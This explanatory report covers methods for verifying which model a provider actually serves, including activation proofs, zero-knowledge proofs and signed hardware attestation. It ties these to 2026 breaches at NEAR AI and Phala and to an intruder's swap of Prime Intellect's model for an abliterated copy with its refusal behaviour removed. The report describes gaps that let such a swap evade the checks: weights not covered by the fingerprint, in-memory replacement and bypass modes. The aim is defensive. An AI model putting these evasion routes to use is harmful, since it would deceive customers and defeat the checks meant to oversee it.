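Every result was on the correct side of the limit, so Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy. But they chose the limits after looking at some of these measurements, which partly explains why there were no false alarms. The comparison of processors covered 400 prompts and three models with about 8 to 10 billion parameters each. V4.1 Flash is far larger, and nobody has published results for it.

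The method's main advantage is its speed. On a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, producing the proof added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. An earlier method, zkLLM, provides a full mathematical proof of the calculation but takes 986 seconds to produce one for a single step. Ong and colleagues calculate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and 18 to check. Another method, SVIP, checks an answer in 5.6 milliseconds, but it requires a detector trained for each model, and its two error rates were 3% and 4.4%.

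### Whether TOPLOC would have caught the substitute

TOPLOC's tests used separate models, not an original and an edited copy. Ong and colleagues warn that small changes from fine-tuning are "significantly harder" to detect, so the test results can't be applied to the Prime Intellect case.

The substitute's activations probably differed most on requests that the original would have refused, since abliteration targets the part of the model that handles them. The difference could have stayed within the limit on a request to format a spreadsheet. Prime Intellect could check this, because it has both sets of weights and its researchers developed the test.

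A proof also cannot show that the advertised model chose the words of an answer, only that it processed them. *INTELLECT-2* describes separate checks on how a machine picked its tokens. Prime Intellect used these checks alongside TOPLOC when it trained the INTELLECT-2 model with the help of machines it did not trust. The operators of those machines earned rewards for valid work and paid penalties for invalid work.

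The company could check a random sample there instead of every answer, because the operators didn't know which answers it would choose. If a substitute model produces 500 answers and a verifier checks 1% of all answers at random, the verifier has a 99.3% chance of checking at least one of the 500 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A provider could use the same approach for its paying customers.

Prime Intellect ran V4.1 Flash on its own cluster, so the company would have been checking itself. To be useful against an intruder with administrative access, the verifier would have had to run on machines the intruder could not reach, with its own copy of this very large model. The verifier would also have needed the text of prompts and answers. Under zero data retention, the company could have checked each sampled answer immediately and then deleted it, or checked only answers to its own test requests.

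*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) later extended this work to detect the theft of a model's weights from the server that runs it. It cites LOGIC, a method that the company Inference.net published in November 2025. LOGIC checks token probabilities instead of activations.

### Statements signed by protected hardware

File checks and TOPLOC both need a trustworthy machine to run the comparison. Attestation relies on the chip maker instead. Some processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can run programs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that is meant to keep even the machine's administrator from reading or altering what is inside. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how providers combine this protection with public code. Together with the instructions in Phala's *Private Inference*, a page from one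 such provider, his account gives this sequence:

1. The provider publishes its source code and the fingerprint of the finished program, which reviewers can compare.
2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The customer's program sends the machine a new random number. The hardware returns a signed statement that includes the fingerprint and this number, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
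4. The customer's program verifies the chip maker's signature and compares the fingerprint with the versions the customer accepts.
5. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the software inside the protected machine can read it.

The customer's own program does the checking, so customers who run the check don't have to take the provider's word for the result. Phala puts the loss of speed at 5 to 15%.

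A request may pass through more than one protected machine. At Phala, a gateway receives the request and forwards it to the machine running the model. Some of the models run at other companies. A valid statement from the gateway doesn't establish what the next machine is running, so the customer has to check that as well.

### Software and weights

A signed statement about software doesn't automatically cover the weights. The serving program and the weights are usually separate files, and the program may load the weights after the hardware has fingerprinted the program. Phala's page explains how the hardware measures the software and its configuration, but doesn't state that the hardware measures the weights.

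A provider can close this gap by writing the weights' expected fingerprint into the public program and having the program load only files that match it. If the program contained the fingerprint of DeepSeek's September weights, an intruder who swapped the files would also have to change the program, which would change the program's fingerprint in the signed statement. A customer who checked the statement would see the mismatch. But if the program loads whatever files are stored under the name "deepseek-v4.1-flash", the statement would be the same before and after the swap.

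Customers therefore have to read the public code, or rely on someone who has, to learn what the statement covers. They also need to know which weights they want. Attestation can establish that a machine runs a particular model, but not that the model refuses anything. Phala's list of protected models includes some that it sells as uncensored.

### The intrusion at NEAR AI

Two incidents in November 2026 tested how much protection these machines give in practice. In the first, an intruder got into NEAR AI, a company that runs open-weight models on protected hardware. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, attributes the breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served its models. SGLang ran inside the protected environment, so any code an intruder ran through SGLang also ran inside that environment.

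The company says the intruder could have watched requests, including those in confidential mode, as one server processed them on 8 November. The intruder reached other systems from that server and downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories and other data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the protected environment. NEAR AI found no sign of access to stored conversations in its chat product.

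Miller agrees that SGLang was the root cause, but he adds that NEAR AI had not protected an administrative function of SGLang well enough, and that a bug in the company's own software let an outside request reach that function. Neither fault appears in NEAR AI's report. Miller's account is more convincing on this point because he links to the company's public code, so others can check his claims. He also dates the attack to 6 to 8 November, while the company says the intruder could have seen requests only on 8 November.

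The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted that the company had not named the affected versions or said whether a public fix existed. Other providers that use SGLang need this information to know whether the same attack would work on them. The company had also not said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day.

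The replacement at Prime Intellect began on 8 November as well. No public evidence connects the two intrusions, and Prime Intellect has not named its serving program.

A NEAR AI customer who checked the signed statement on 8 November would probably have found it valid. The hardware takes its fingerprint when the software starts, and the intruder exploited software that was already running. An intruder who can run code inside the protected environment may also be able to replace the model's weights in memory without changing the statement. NEAR AI reports no such change.

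### The breach at Phala

Phala's case is less well documented. Miller connects it to the thefts that Dragos detected with decoys, and reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets developers test a system without its full protection. Citing Phala's incident report, Miller says the attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected environment.

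OpenRouter has not named the three providers it removed, but according to Miller, Phala was apparently one of them. He says Phala's traffic through OpenRouter, previously 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, stopped after 11 November. He adds that providers using protected hardware are overrepresented among the three, since all such providers together handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens. That comparison is weak, because a small provider can have a breach as easily as a large one.

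On its product page, Phala calls the absence of logs and its other protections "a property of the build, not a promise". If Miller is right, this wasn't true of the breached server, because staff could run it in a mode without the protection. A customer could have detected this only if the signed statement recorded the mode and the customer's program rejected it. Miller also says that Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases of Phala's live traffic passing through software in a bypass mode.

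An earlier incident at Phala was closer to the one at Prime Intellect, because somebody altered machines instead of reading data. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an attacker who used a bug in its cloud service on 1 June to alter other customers' protected machines. Phala says it has undone every unauthorized change. The owners could have detected a change themselves by checking a new signed statement, if the attacker had altered something the hardware measures.

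### Whether the hardware did its job

Miller defends the hardware in both November cases. He writes that it worked at NEAR AI while other software failed, and that proper use of it should have stopped the attack at Phala. NEAR AI similarly says that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the software running inside it. Neither company's intruder is known to have broken the chip's own protection.

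This is a fair defense of the chips, but customers also depend on the software around them. Miller criticizes that software, much of which few people have examined. He knows of only one professional audit, of dstack, a set of programs that both Phala and NEAR AI build on. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), two consultants spent less than three weeks on parts of the code in May and June 2025. That review was 17 months old when the November incidents occurred.

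Phala's *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening* describes later repairs to the software that produces and checks the signed statements. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. It also planned to add a startup check that the graphics processor's protected mode is on. The graphics processor does most of a model's calculations, so a signed statement that covers only the main processor leaves out a large part of the system.

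Volunteers do much of the remaining checking. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, reviewed dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software from July onward. According to Miller, it warned in August that SGLang's administrative functions lacked a password, and in September that only one other program kept outsiders from reaching them. It missed the two other flaws that the attacker used, but its warnings described a danger that NEAR AI could have removed months earlier. An outsider could not have given such warnings to a provider whose code was private.

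Reviews can also miss a flaw in plain view. Venice, a reseller of private inference, encrypts prompts and answers, but a researcher known as KTibow found that Venice's servers handled part of the key exchange outside the encryption. An insider or intruder at Venice could have used this to read customers' answers. Miller reports that four volunteer reviews since March, including one of his own, missed the problem.

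### Records for a later review

Some of these methods would also help customers after an incident. Prime Intellect's customers had no record of which answers came from the substitute. A provider can keep evidence about its software without keeping anyone's prompts. Miller describes public logs of signed statements and code changes, which let a reviewer check later what ran on a particular day. Phala issues a signed receipt for every answer, with the answer's fingerprint and a reference to the machine that produced it.

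A TOPLOC proof could do something similar for the calculation. If Prime Intellect had sent one with each answer, a customer who saved the prompt, answer and proof could have had them tested against the original weights weeks later. This would be useful only if the test can distinguish the abliterated copy from the original. Prime Intellect could check that with the files it already has.
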